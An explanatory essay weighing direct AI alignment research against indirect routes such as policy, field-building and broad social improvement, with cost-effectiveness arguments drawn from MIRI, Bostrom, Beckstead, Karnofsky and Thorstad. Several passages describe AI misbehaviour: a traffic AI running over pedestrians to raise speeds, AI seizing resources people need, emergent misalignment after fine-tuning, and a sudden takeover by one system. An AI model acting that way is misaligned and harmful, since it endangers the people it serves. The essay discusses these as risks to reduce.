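# Direct research on Friendly AI or indirect routes: which reduces AI risk more per dollar?

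## What is being compared?

A donor who wants to lower the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can spend a million dollars in several ways. The money could pay for research on making such systems safe, a campaign for international limits on AI, training for people who might do safety research in ten years' time, or projects that make people and institutions more competent in general. A researcher with a free year faces the same choice. The argument over which use does the most good took shape around 2010 at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its members worried most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

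Direct research is technical work, theoretical or experimental, on making advanced AI safe. Indirect routes are all other ways of lowering the risk. They are not necessarily less valuable, since a treaty might well reduce the risk more than a technical result would.

### Friendly AI and alignment

The aim of direct research was first called Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, defined it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covered behaviour and left open what design would produce it. The behaviour had to last while the system improved itself, perhaps far beyond the human level, which ruled out any design that stays safe only because the AI is not very clever or believes something false.

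He divided the task into content, acquisition and structure. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what friendly behaviour is, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was specific to the field, because anyone who builds a capable AI must solve the general problem of learning anyway.

Yudkowsky used the example of a computer that runs a city's traffic to explain why good behaviour needs research of its own. A Friendly controller reduces congestion because people want to get where they are going. A controller whose only goal is fast traffic might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds, not out of malice but because nothing in its goals counts against doing so.

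Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the point in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They argued that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so intelligence and goals can vary independently. They added that almost any goal, even proving a mathematical conjecture, is easier to reach with more resources, including those people need to live. They answered the objection that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral by pointing out that some clever people are immoral and some people of little intelligence are decent. This reply shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it includes no estimate of how often a particular way of building AI would produce bad ones. At the time, nobody had a system capable enough to test that.

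"Alignment" began to replace "Friendly AI" in late 2014 and displaced it within a few years. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant from MIRI reported that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same participant recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the word. Another participant later asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), came out on 23 December with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to what Yudkowsky had meant by "Friendly AI" in 2001. A second thread, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*,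 dates the word's wider spread to 2018, when a newsletter and a discussion forum adopted it in their names.

Alignment has come to mean less than Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described the usual sense of alignment as getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. This definition doesn't require the wants to be good, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned but not Friendly. A donor who pays for alignment research therefore funds only part of what Yudkowsky was after. Whose wishes the AI serves, and what happens when many people deploy many AIs, are left largely to politics. About half of Critch's motive for writing was his concern that research on one person and one AI would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

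### From theory to experiment

Friendly AI research has changed more than its name. In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser still wrote of developing "the mathematics of Friendly AI". Nobody could build such an AI, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* explains that MIRI worked on formal problems because it lacked knowledge of how the AI would be designed.

One of those problems illustrates the research a donor was funding. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that plays this game against an exact copy of itself. The two programs must make the same move, so each does better if they cooperate. But a program that uses standard causal reasoning holds its opponent's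 move fixed while varying its own, so it defects. Fixing this requires a theory of what "would happen" if a program did something it is certain not to do, and no such theory existed.

Soares and Fallenstein justified such work by analogy with chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the idea gave later programmers the concepts they needed to judge whether a practical shortcut was sound. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application had come before theory in many fields, but held that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

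Taylor and co-authors (2016) wrote a second MIRI agenda that was closer to existing technology. It covered how to specify objectives for advanced machine-learning systems, and how to keep such systems from doing great harm when the objective is slightly wrong. Direct research in 2026 also includes experiments on language models that the public already uses. Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, studies what its founder Owain Evans and others call emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly on unrelated questions as well. Such experiments produce results within weeks, and other laboratories can repeat them.

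Old objections to Friendly AI research thus need checking before anyone applies them to the present field. For example, the objection that theory about an unknown machine will probably turn out irrelevant is a serious argument against the 2014 agenda, but it doesn't apply to experiments on a running model. Those experiments raise a different concern, that findings about today's models may not hold for much more capable ones.

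### Research for others, or building the AI oneself

In 2001 Yudkowsky described the institute's goal as the deliberate creation of a "seed AI", a system that would improve itself until it surpassed human beings. Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 post for MIRI that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or an organisation like it, creating Friendly AI, while he himself was less confident that MIRI should try and hoped it would never have to. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they agreed as a compromise that the charity would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would build a smarter-than-human intelligence only "as necessary".

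Muehlhauser had a practical reason for doubt, since few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building AI first. But he kept the option open because he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades off, when too little time would remain to develop the mathematics.

The two plans have different costs and fail for different reasons. Building the AI oneself means paying for a whole AI programme and finishing before less careful competitors. Research for others costs far less, but it protects people only if those who build advanced AI learn of the results and use them. Yudkowsky saw this in 2001, when he counted winning the support of other AI projects as part of the institute's strategy. The objection that a small charity cannot build advanced AI before large companies do is therefore a good one against building the AI oneself, but a weak one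 against research for others, which depends instead on whether the companies adopt the findings. A donor to direct research today is nearly always paying for research for others.

### The indirect routes

Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed technical research, strategic research and raising awareness as work that the institutes in Berkeley and Oxford were already doing. In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser named better technological forecasting, better science in general, and the spread of rationality and effective altruism (trying to do as much good as possible with given means) as competing uses of the same money. Including proposals others have made since, the options are roughly as follows.

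| Route | How it would lower AI risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, including slowing AI down | Developers face limits, and safety work gains time | An international agreement that bans AI above a set level of capability |
| Strategy research | Donors and governments choose better among the other routes | A study of how to make an AI arms race less likely |
| Forecasting | Governments and researchers get earlier warning | A method for predicting when AI will reach a given ability |
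| Raising awareness | More people and money come to the problem | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| Field-building | More people become able to do safety research | A stipend that lets a mathematics graduate spend six months with a safety team |
| Human enhancement | Abler minds work on the problem | A $20,000 grant to Gene Smith for an open-source tool that predicts intelligence from DNA |
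| Broad social improvement | Society handles every hard problem better, AI among them | An end to iodine deficiency in India, which might yield thousands more first-rate thinkers two generations on |

Some of these are long shots even to their supporters. The funder of the DNA tool expected its predictions to be only very loosely related to a person's actual IQ, and Muehlhauser offered the iodine case as an illustration but said he did not think it likely. Whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, belongs with human enhancement because its advocates hope the copies would do the safety research. MIRI used to favor technical research but now puts policy and awareness ahead of it.

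Some work falls between direct research and indirect routes. An evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. The testing is technical work, but it doesn't in itself make the model safer. The risk falls when a company fixes the model or holds it back, or when a regulator intervenes.

Critch went further and argued that the most important thing a computer scientist can do against existential risk is to show that regulators' future demands are feasible. For example, if a government wants companies to be able to explain what their AI systems do, but the necessary technique is ten years of research away, companies can refuse on the grounds that the demand is impossible. Refusing becomes much harder once somebody has published a working version. Evaluations and research for regulators are both direct under the definition above,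 but much of their benefit comes through policy, so a donor who thinks AI policy is hopeless should rate them lower too.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many donors in this field compare options with a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave its three factors exact definitions:

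- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

As an invented example, suppose that a line of research receives $10 million a year and that a 1% increase in its resources would solve 0.05% of the problem. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would solve 0.05%. If the same line already received $1 billion a year, $100,000 would be an increase of only 0.01% and, at the same tractability, would solve 0.0005%, a hundredth as much.

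All the routes aim to reduce AI risk, and a percentage point of reduction is worth the same whichever route achieves it, so importance largely drops out of the formula. The comparison then depends on how far extra resources would advance each route (tractability) and how much it already has (neglectedness). Broad social improvement is a partial exception, since healthier children are worth having whatever happens with AI. Tractability and neglectedness must refer to the same pool of money. It is an easy mistake to combine the small budget of one research topic with the progress expected from a 1% rise in all AI safety spending, which makes the topic look far more cost-effective than it is.

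The formula ends with marginal value, the good that the next dollar does. Average value is all the good done so far divided by all the money spent. The two differ when the early money went to the best opportunities. A team that made ten discoveries with its first million dollars has an average cost of $100,000 per discovery, but if it now lacks good researchers rather than money, another $100,000 may produce no more. A good track record is therefore weak evidence for a further grant. This matters more now than it did in 2010 because safety research has far more funding.

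Marginal value can also rise with spending. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that regulation and bans bring no benefit until their supporters reach a threshold of political power, whereas support for a favoured technology starts to help immediately. A dollar given to a political campaign should then be valued at the small chance that it changes the outcome, multiplied by the full value of that change. That product may be large or negligible, and the campaign's results so far do not show which.

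The comparison also depends on how much money each area would receive anyway. In 2020, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on a scale he called entirely subjective. He gave work on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions 1 out of 10 for helpfulness against existential risk, and noted that technology companies have a strong incentive to fund it because they need such reliability to sell products. He gave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but expected its neglect score to fall from 8 in 2015 to 2 in 2030 as other researchers entered the field. He expected the neglect score for the theory of agents and decisions that MIRI had pursued to fall only from 9 to 7.

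## What is the argument for funding Friendly AI research first?

In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued that research on Friendly AI might be an unusually efficient way to do good. He presented the argument as a sketch and listed the places where a critic might break it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, on whose doctoral thesis he relied, suggested a version in five steps but did not necessarily endorse it. In plainer words, it runs as follows:

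1. Almost everything that matters lies in humanity's future.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops, far more than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising project of this kind.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

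In his thesis, Beckstead had examined the case for the first step, and Bostrom was finishing a book largely about the second. Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most dubious and the least explored by earlier writers.

### How large the future could be

The first step rests on an argument that Bostrom named astronomical waste. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and people who settled other planets might last far longer. If humanity dies out early, the lives that could have been lived in that time are lost. *The scope of longtermism*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports estimates of the expected number of future lives that range from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. Even the lowest estimate is more than a thousand times the number of people alive now, which is about 8 billion. On that estimate, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves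 10 million lives in expectation, meaning the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. If humanity can last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, quotes Bostrom's figure, a delay of over 10 million years for each percentage point. Kaas also cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who counted the galaxies that become unreachable as the universe expands. In their model, a year's delay loses about one galaxy out of 6.3 billion if the colonists travel at the speed of light, which makes it about as bad as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction.

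Muehlhauser therefore ranked reducing existential risk above faster economic development and charity for people alive today. He did not claim it must come first among all ways of shaping the future, because Beckstead had argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that Bostrom's reasoning also supports other lasting improvements.

The size of the loss also depends on what would come after humanity. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that if humans die out, another civilisation may eventually fill the same part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mainly change who lives there. After an AI catastrophe the successor might be the AI itself, so the value of preventing the catastrophe is the difference in value between a human future and the AI's. Bostrom's full figure can stand if the AI's future would be worthless, but it should be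 cut heavily if that future might be nearly as good as ours.

### Why everything might pass through AI

Muehlhauser thought that machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would probably arrive unless a global catastrophe halted science first. He expected it to be so effective that the values built into it, deliberately or by accident, could override every other trend in society. He compared this to sending a probe to colonise distant solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. After the launch, people on Earth can affect those systems only through what they put in the probe. Similarly, a school reform or an election would affect the far future only by changing the AI that people build.

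The comparison assumes a single launch that nobody can correct. It fits a sudden takeover by one system much better than a slow change in which many companies and governments build AI and repair their mistakes as they go. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding notes that a future "dominated by AI" could have software in power, or emulated human brains, or people who modify themselves until most of their intelligence counts as artificial. He argues that such dominance need not come quickly, and that even fast development need not be concentrated in a few hands. If he is right, people could expect AI to shape the future more than anything else and still expect laws and institutions to matter for decades.

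Even with a single launch, the probe comparison leaves room for indirect routes. A probe's contents depend on who builds it, how much time they have and whose advice they take. A treaty that gives the builders five more years changes those contents, and so does a training programme that supplies better engineers. Muehlhauser accepted this, and allowed that even ordinary charity might do the most good if enough of its indirect effects reached the people who make decisions about AI.

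### Why research rather than another route?

The argument for funding Friendly AI research first depends on the claim that it is the most promising project for improving how AI turns out. If the future is nearly all that matters and AI will determine how it goes, donors should pay close attention to AI. But those premises support funding policy, field-building, strategy research and anything else that improves the outcome, as well as technical research.

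The number of future lives multiplies the value of every route's risk reduction equally, so it can't settle the matter either. In a 2013 remark that appears in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism*, Yudkowsky advised anyone comparing two projects against existential risk to ask how much the next unit of effort adds to the probability of an acceptable outcome, and to leave out the number of lives saved. The size of the future changes the ranking only when a route has important costs or benefits apart from its effect on the risk.

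Muehlhauser's list of alternatives to Friendly AI research ranged from strategy research on AI risk to better science in general. It did not explicitly include slowing AI down, which is now one of the main options.

One argument for funding Friendly AI research first is that it deals with the design of the AI itself, while the other routes deal with the people around it. But a direct method isn't always an efficient one. For example, redesigning car brakes is a more direct way to reduce road deaths than lowering the speed limit, but it doesn't necessarily save more lives per dollar.

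A better reason to fund Friendly AI research first was that few people were working on it. In 2015 MIRI described itself as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on alignment. A donor who believed this could reasonably expect even a small grant to fund some of the field's first results, whereas a grant to improve science in general would add to an enormous existing effort. This reason has weakened as other funders and AI companies have taken up safety research. It never favoured Friendly AI research over strategy research, which hardly anyone was doing in 2013 either.

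Concluding that the "most promising" route should be funded first also requires an estimate of marginal value, but the five steps include no such estimate for any route.

### Can tiny chances carry the argument?

The first step depends on what Muehlhauser called risk neutrality. A risk-neutral donor values a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people as much as saving one person for certain. Many people are not risk-neutral, and some philosophers defend that attitude. On what Thorstad calls non-fanatical views, a very small chance of a vast benefit counts for much less than its expected value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill answered in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the case for putting the far future first follows from a much broader set of moral and decision-theoretic views than its critics suppose.

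In 2015 MIRI said it considered an AI catastrophe highly probable if nobody worked to prevent one, and denied that it was betting on a tiny chance. It said it would turn to other projects if it thought the risk very unlikely, and it did not want donations made "just in case". MIRI was replying to critics who had compared its argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, if refused, to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat, a large enough number of victims seems to make paying the better bet.

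The reply distinguishes the chance that the catastrophe happens from the chance that one person's contribution prevents it. Bostrom told MIRI that any individual's chance of preventing it is very small, and compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign. A single volunteer almost never decides the election, but nobody thinks this makes campaigns pointless. Yudkowsky said the charge would be fair only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and its defenders used the huge payoff to cut off further discussion.

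The mugging comparison therefore fails for AI risk as a cause, but it may still hold for particular projects within it. A catastrophe could be likely while a particular research programme has almost no chance of preventing it, perhaps because its theory applies to a kind of AI that nobody builds. A donor who distrusts tiny probabilities should ask how likely the whole programme is to succeed if other people fund it fully. If the chance is a few per cent, the donor's small contribution resembles the volunteer's, but if it is one in a billion, the mugging comparison applies.

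Thorstad objects to the first step on other grounds. He defines longtermism as the claim that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. He thinks this is true of some decisions, but far fewer than longtermists suppose.

Thorstad's example of a case where it may hold is the Space Guard Survey, which the United States Congress funded. Since the 1990s the survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Using the lowest estimate of future lives, Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life. That is correct if the total chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity this century is one in a million, since $70 million then buys 10 million expected lives. But his one-in-a-million figure is the chance of extinction if a large asteroid strikes, and he estimates that such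 a strike happens in only one of every 6,000 centuries. With both figures the cost is about $42,000 per life, well above the several thousand dollars for which he says a good charity can save someone today. On the highest estimate of future lives, it is still a tiny fraction of a cent. So even in this favourable example, the result depends on how many future lives one expects.

Thorstad then gives three reasons why most decisions are less favourable. The first is that very large long-term effects are usually very improbable. As evidence, he cites economists who looked for lasting damage in the parts of Japan and Vietnam that American bombers hit hardest. Half a century after the bombing, they found no statistically significant difference from other areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

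Thorstad's second reason is that good and bad long-term effects tend to cancel in expectation. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed history, but nobody can yet say whether for better or worse. Few predictions made even 20 or 30 years ahead have been tested, and he knows of no study that checks predictions over centuries, outside a few narrow scientific fields.

The third is that people choose from the options they know about. A donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness picks from perhaps half a dozen charities, none of which is likely to transform the world. Some physically possible use of the money might treat exactly the children whose later lives would do so, but the donor can't identify those children.

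These reasons don't apply equally to AI. The bombed cities recovered because people survived to rebuild them, so their recovery is weak evidence about extinction. The difficulty of telling good effects from bad ones is more serious. Astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and say with confidence that finding a dangerous one helps. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and research meant to make AI safer may also make it more powerful. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the claim that long-term effects fade, arguing that values and institutions may become locked in during this century. If so, what happens now could last, but a donor still has to find out which projects have good effects.

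The third reason is the most practical for a donor. The donor has to choose among existing teams and their proposals, even if a perfect research programme is possible.

### How far to trust a rough estimate

Someone might accept all of this and still support research because a rough calculation gives it an enormous expected value. Karnofsky argued against this reasoning in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He objected to donors multiplying several guesses together and giving to whichever charity has the highest result, without considering how reliable the guesses are.

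Karnofsky compared this to choosing a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars over an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, because three enthusiastic reviews may be a fluke. He proposed treating estimates of charities similarly. The donor starts with a prior, a view of how much good charities of that kind usually do, and moves further towards the new estimate the more reliable it is.

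If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), there is an exact rule, which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell. The adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the rule becomes:

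adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

Here "error" means the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose a well-studied project has an estimate of 4, in arbitrary units of good done per dollar, and an error of 1. Its adjusted value is 4 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. A speculative project with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3 has an adjusted value of 10 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1. The well-studied project therefore has twice the adjusted value, despite its lower estimate. If the speculative project's error were 10, its adjusted value would fall to about 0.1.

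Karnofsky used the same rule to dismiss the mugger. If someone claims a benefit of X, with an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X²). For large X this is roughly 1 ÷ X, so the larger the claimed benefit, the less attention it deserves. A donor who simply assumed a 99.99% chance that the claim was false would correct far too little.

In the comments on the post, Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. But he denied that this counts against choosing the option with the highest expected value, because a properly calculated expected value already includes the adjustment. He also thought a bell curve was the wrong distribution for cases like the mugger's.

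Kaas developed this last objection in his reply, which MIRI paid for. In the example with an estimate of 10, Karnofsky's prior makes a true value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. A donor who starts with that prior has all but ruled out exceptional charities before looking at any evidence, yet such charities exist. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who observed that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a bell curve, only one charity in tens of thousands should be four standard deviations above the average, and only one in hundreds of billions should be seven above.

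Shulman argued that if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some projects that protect it, such as asteroid tracking, must be immensely cost-effective. A donor who is almost certain that no charity is immensely cost-effective would therefore have to conclude that humanity has no long future. This is absurd, because statistics about charities can't be good evidence for that conclusion.

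Kaas then tried a prior with a fatter tail, which makes extreme values more likely. In his example, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind is a thousand times rarer and a hundred times better, so on the prior alone it is a ten times worse bet. It would become the better bet if the evidence for it were somewhat more than ten times as strong as the evidence for the first. That would be hard for a speculative project to achieve, but not impossible. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* adds that shrinking an estimate matters much less when the best projects really are far better than the average.

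A donor also risks counting the same doubt twice. If the person who made the estimate already lowered it because high returns are rare, a donor who lowers it again for that reason will make it too low.

In the discussion of *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with the title and always had. He thought that a chance of vast benefit neither rules a donation out nor shows that it is a good one. Kaas accepted that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness, and that donors must investigate each charity separately and check whether extra money would do harm. The two therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. AI safety can still be a good cause under Karnofsky's rule, but Kaas's reply doesn't show that any particular organisation deserves a grant.

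The rule is more useful for comparing routes within AI safety, where the stakes are the same but the reliability of the estimates differs widely. An experiment that repairs a fault in a running model has a modest benefit that others can check. A plan to improve humanity's wisdom over 50 years may have a much higher estimated benefit with a much larger error, so a donor should shrink that estimate more. The rule doesn't always favor technical work, though, because estimates of the benefit of a theory for aligning an AI that nobody knows how to build also have a very large error.

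### If only people now alive count

The first step fails for people who give no weight to bringing future people into existence, because they don't count the 10¹³ lives. They can still have a reason to work on AI risk if powerful AI arrives within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

Kaas tried to show how strong that case is using an estimate from a talk by Anna Salamon, a former MIRI researcher, who put the benefit of research on AI risk at eight existing lives per dollar. By his figures, international aid saved a life for about $1,000, so even if Salamon's estimate had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being right, the research would roughly match aid. But her estimate is extraordinarily high, because if it held for a billion dollars of spending, that money would save everyone on Earth.

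It is safer to calculate how much AI work would have to reduce the risk to match the best ordinary charities. Suppose those charities save a life for $5,000, in line with the several thousand dollars that Thorstad cites. A billion dollars would then save 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation, a billion dollars of AI work would have to lower the risk of all 8 billion people dying by 0.0025 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 10%, this is one four-thousandth of it.

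The threshold is low and does not depend on space colonies or the year one billion. Meeting it requires a much less extreme belief than Salamon's figure does, so a sceptical prior would discount that belief less. The donor must still accept a small chance of saving everybody over a near-certainty of saving some. The threshold also applies to every kind of work on AI, so a campaign or a training programme can meet it as easily as a laboratory.

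Caring only about people now alive does change the ranking in one respect, because delay matters much more. Kaas notes that about 1.8 people die every second, which comes to some 57 million a year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 0.7 percentage points to be justified. That is an upper limit, since no one expects AI to prevent every death at once. Bostrom, who counts future lives too, calculates that a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it avoids these deaths, so it compares better with a pause if only the living count. Better health and education should also be valued more on this view, because their ordinary benefits are no longer negligible compared with trillions of future lives.

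## Could broader improvements to the world do as much?

Better schools, sounder science, wiser governments and calmer international relations might all leave humanity better able to handle advanced AI. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls such work broad and contrasts it with targeted work. Broad work, such as funding better teaching for talented children, relies on benefits that spread in unpredictable ways. Targeted work aims at a specific effect on the future, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. AI safety research is mostly targeted.

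Beckstead calls the indirect benefits of helping someone "ripple effects", and Karnofsky calls them "flow-through effects". When a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child benefits first, but the parents also have more free time, the school spends less on special teaching, and the child may grow up to earn more and invent things that other people use. If such effects continue for generations, they could outweigh the original benefit.

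EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates two things people often confuse: the number of steps between an action and its result, and the number of paths by which the action could produce that result. Mosquito nets involve few of either, since a charity hands out a net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk through many paths, each with many steps.

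### Changing humanity's trajectory

Bostrom's astronomical waste argument seems to favour targeted work against extinction. Beckstead sets it out in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large.
3. If so, what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
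5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, the best action depends mainly on how much each option reduces existential risk.
6. The best action therefore depends mainly on how much each option reduces existential risk.

Beckstead accepts the first three steps. In the other three, he replaces reducing existential risk with changing humanity's development trajectory. This trajectory is roughly how wealth, technology, happiness, culture and everything else that matters will develop over time, and a trajectory change is a lasting change to it. Preventing extinction is an extreme example, and giving the next generation slightly better moral values might be a small one.

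Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. The expected value is 90. Cutting the risk to 9% raises it to 91. Leaving the risk at 10% but making the future 1% better if humanity survives raises it to 90.9, which is nearly as good. Beckstead grants that preventing a catastrophe would be better than making a small trajectory change, but thinks the small change may be much easier to achieve.

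His version also appeals to some people who see no value in creating extra lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves many later centuries much worse off. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people of those later centuries would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the community has harmed none of them, yet its choice seems plainly wrong. Beckstead concludes that the quality of future lives matters no matter who lives them, and that improving a million lives matters a million times as much as improving one. Someone who accepts this but sees no value in creating extra lives could rank a lasting improvement in people's lives above preventing extinction.

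Most good deeds don't change the world's long-term trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else soon would have, so he mainly gave people electric light earlier. The American constitution is different because other delegates could easily have written another document, and this one became hard to alter once the country had adopted it.

People can rarely recognise such moments in advance or know what to do about them. Beckstead therefore suggested in his thesis that the best way to produce small trajectory changes may be very indirect, through education, science, politics and the spread of humanitarian values. This assumes that wiser and kinder people will make better choices at turning points nobody can now identify. The assumption is reasonable, but it does little to help a donor choose between a school and a scientific institute.

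### The iodine example as a chain

In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser gives an example of how broad work might affect AI. Ending iodine deficiency in India might produce extra thinkers, who could help humanity through a dangerous century.

The early part of the chain is more plausible than it sounds. Iodised salt costs a few cents per person a year, and severe iodine deficiency lowers a child's IQ by about 12 points on average. A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If a population's mean IQ rises from 97 to 100, with the usual standard deviation of 15, the share of people above 145 roughly doubles, from 0.07% to 0.13%. That is more than 600 additional people per million children.

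The later part is much weaker. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier links have held.

| Link | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The donation brings lasting iodised salt that would not have come otherwise | 60% | 60% |
| Thousands more first-rate thinkers grow up as a result | 20% | 12% |
| The outcome of advanced AI is still open 50 years later | 8% | 1% |
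| Enough of these thinkers work on AI, or advise those who do | 20% | 0.2% |
| Their work turns a bad outcome into a good one | 10% | 0.02% |

Each of the five links could hold, but the chance that all of them do is only about 1 in 5,000. Adding a sixth link with a 50% chance of holding would halve that.

The third link depends on delay. The 8% figure assumes a 5% chance each year that AI settles the matter for good or ill, which leaves a chance of 0.95^50, or about 8%, that the matter is still unsettled after 50 years. If the benefits arrived after 10 years, the third link would have a 60% chance and the whole chain about one in 700. If AI were twice as likely to settle the matter each year, the original 50-year chain would have only about one chance in 80,000. A donor who expects powerful AI soon should therefore discount even good projects very heavily if they are slow.

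This calculation understates the value of iodine in one respect, because it follows a single path. The same children might also become better voters, officials or diplomats, and each possibility adds to the total. But every path requires the salt programme to succeed and AI to remain unsettled for 50 years. On the figures in the table, the chance of both is about 5%, so adding paths cannot raise the total above that. Some paths would also increase the risk, since a gifted engineer may take a job making AI more powerful.

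Direct research also depends on a series of steps. The researchers must find something true, it must apply to the systems that companies later build, and the companies must use it. These steps are usually fewer and happen sooner than those for broader improvements, though a theoretical programme that needs 30 years to finish would have only a 21% chance of being in time, on the same assumption of 5% a year.

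### The case for building general capacity

In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead described the choice as one between preparing for specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to handle many possible ones. He called his thoughts preliminary.

The main argument for general capacity is that people are bad at guessing which specific problems will matter. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a telephone and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste their time, because they know nothing about electricity. They would do more by becoming a teacher or defending science against its religious and political enemies.

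The EA Forum entry quotes two similar arguments. Brian Tomasik thinks that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong concrete issue, but might have been right to promote peace, reflection and better institutions. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who devotes his life to preventing the end of humanity. He would have studied the Devil and the Apocalypse, even though he could have made a small but real contribution by investing or doing science.

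Broad work is useful even if the donor has misjudged the threat. A technique for controlling language models does little good if the next catastrophe is a pandemic, whereas a government that makes better decisions will handle both more competently. This advantage is smaller for a donor who has already decided to work on AI risk. For that donor, the advantage is only that broad work can help with different kinds of AI and different ways AI could go wrong.

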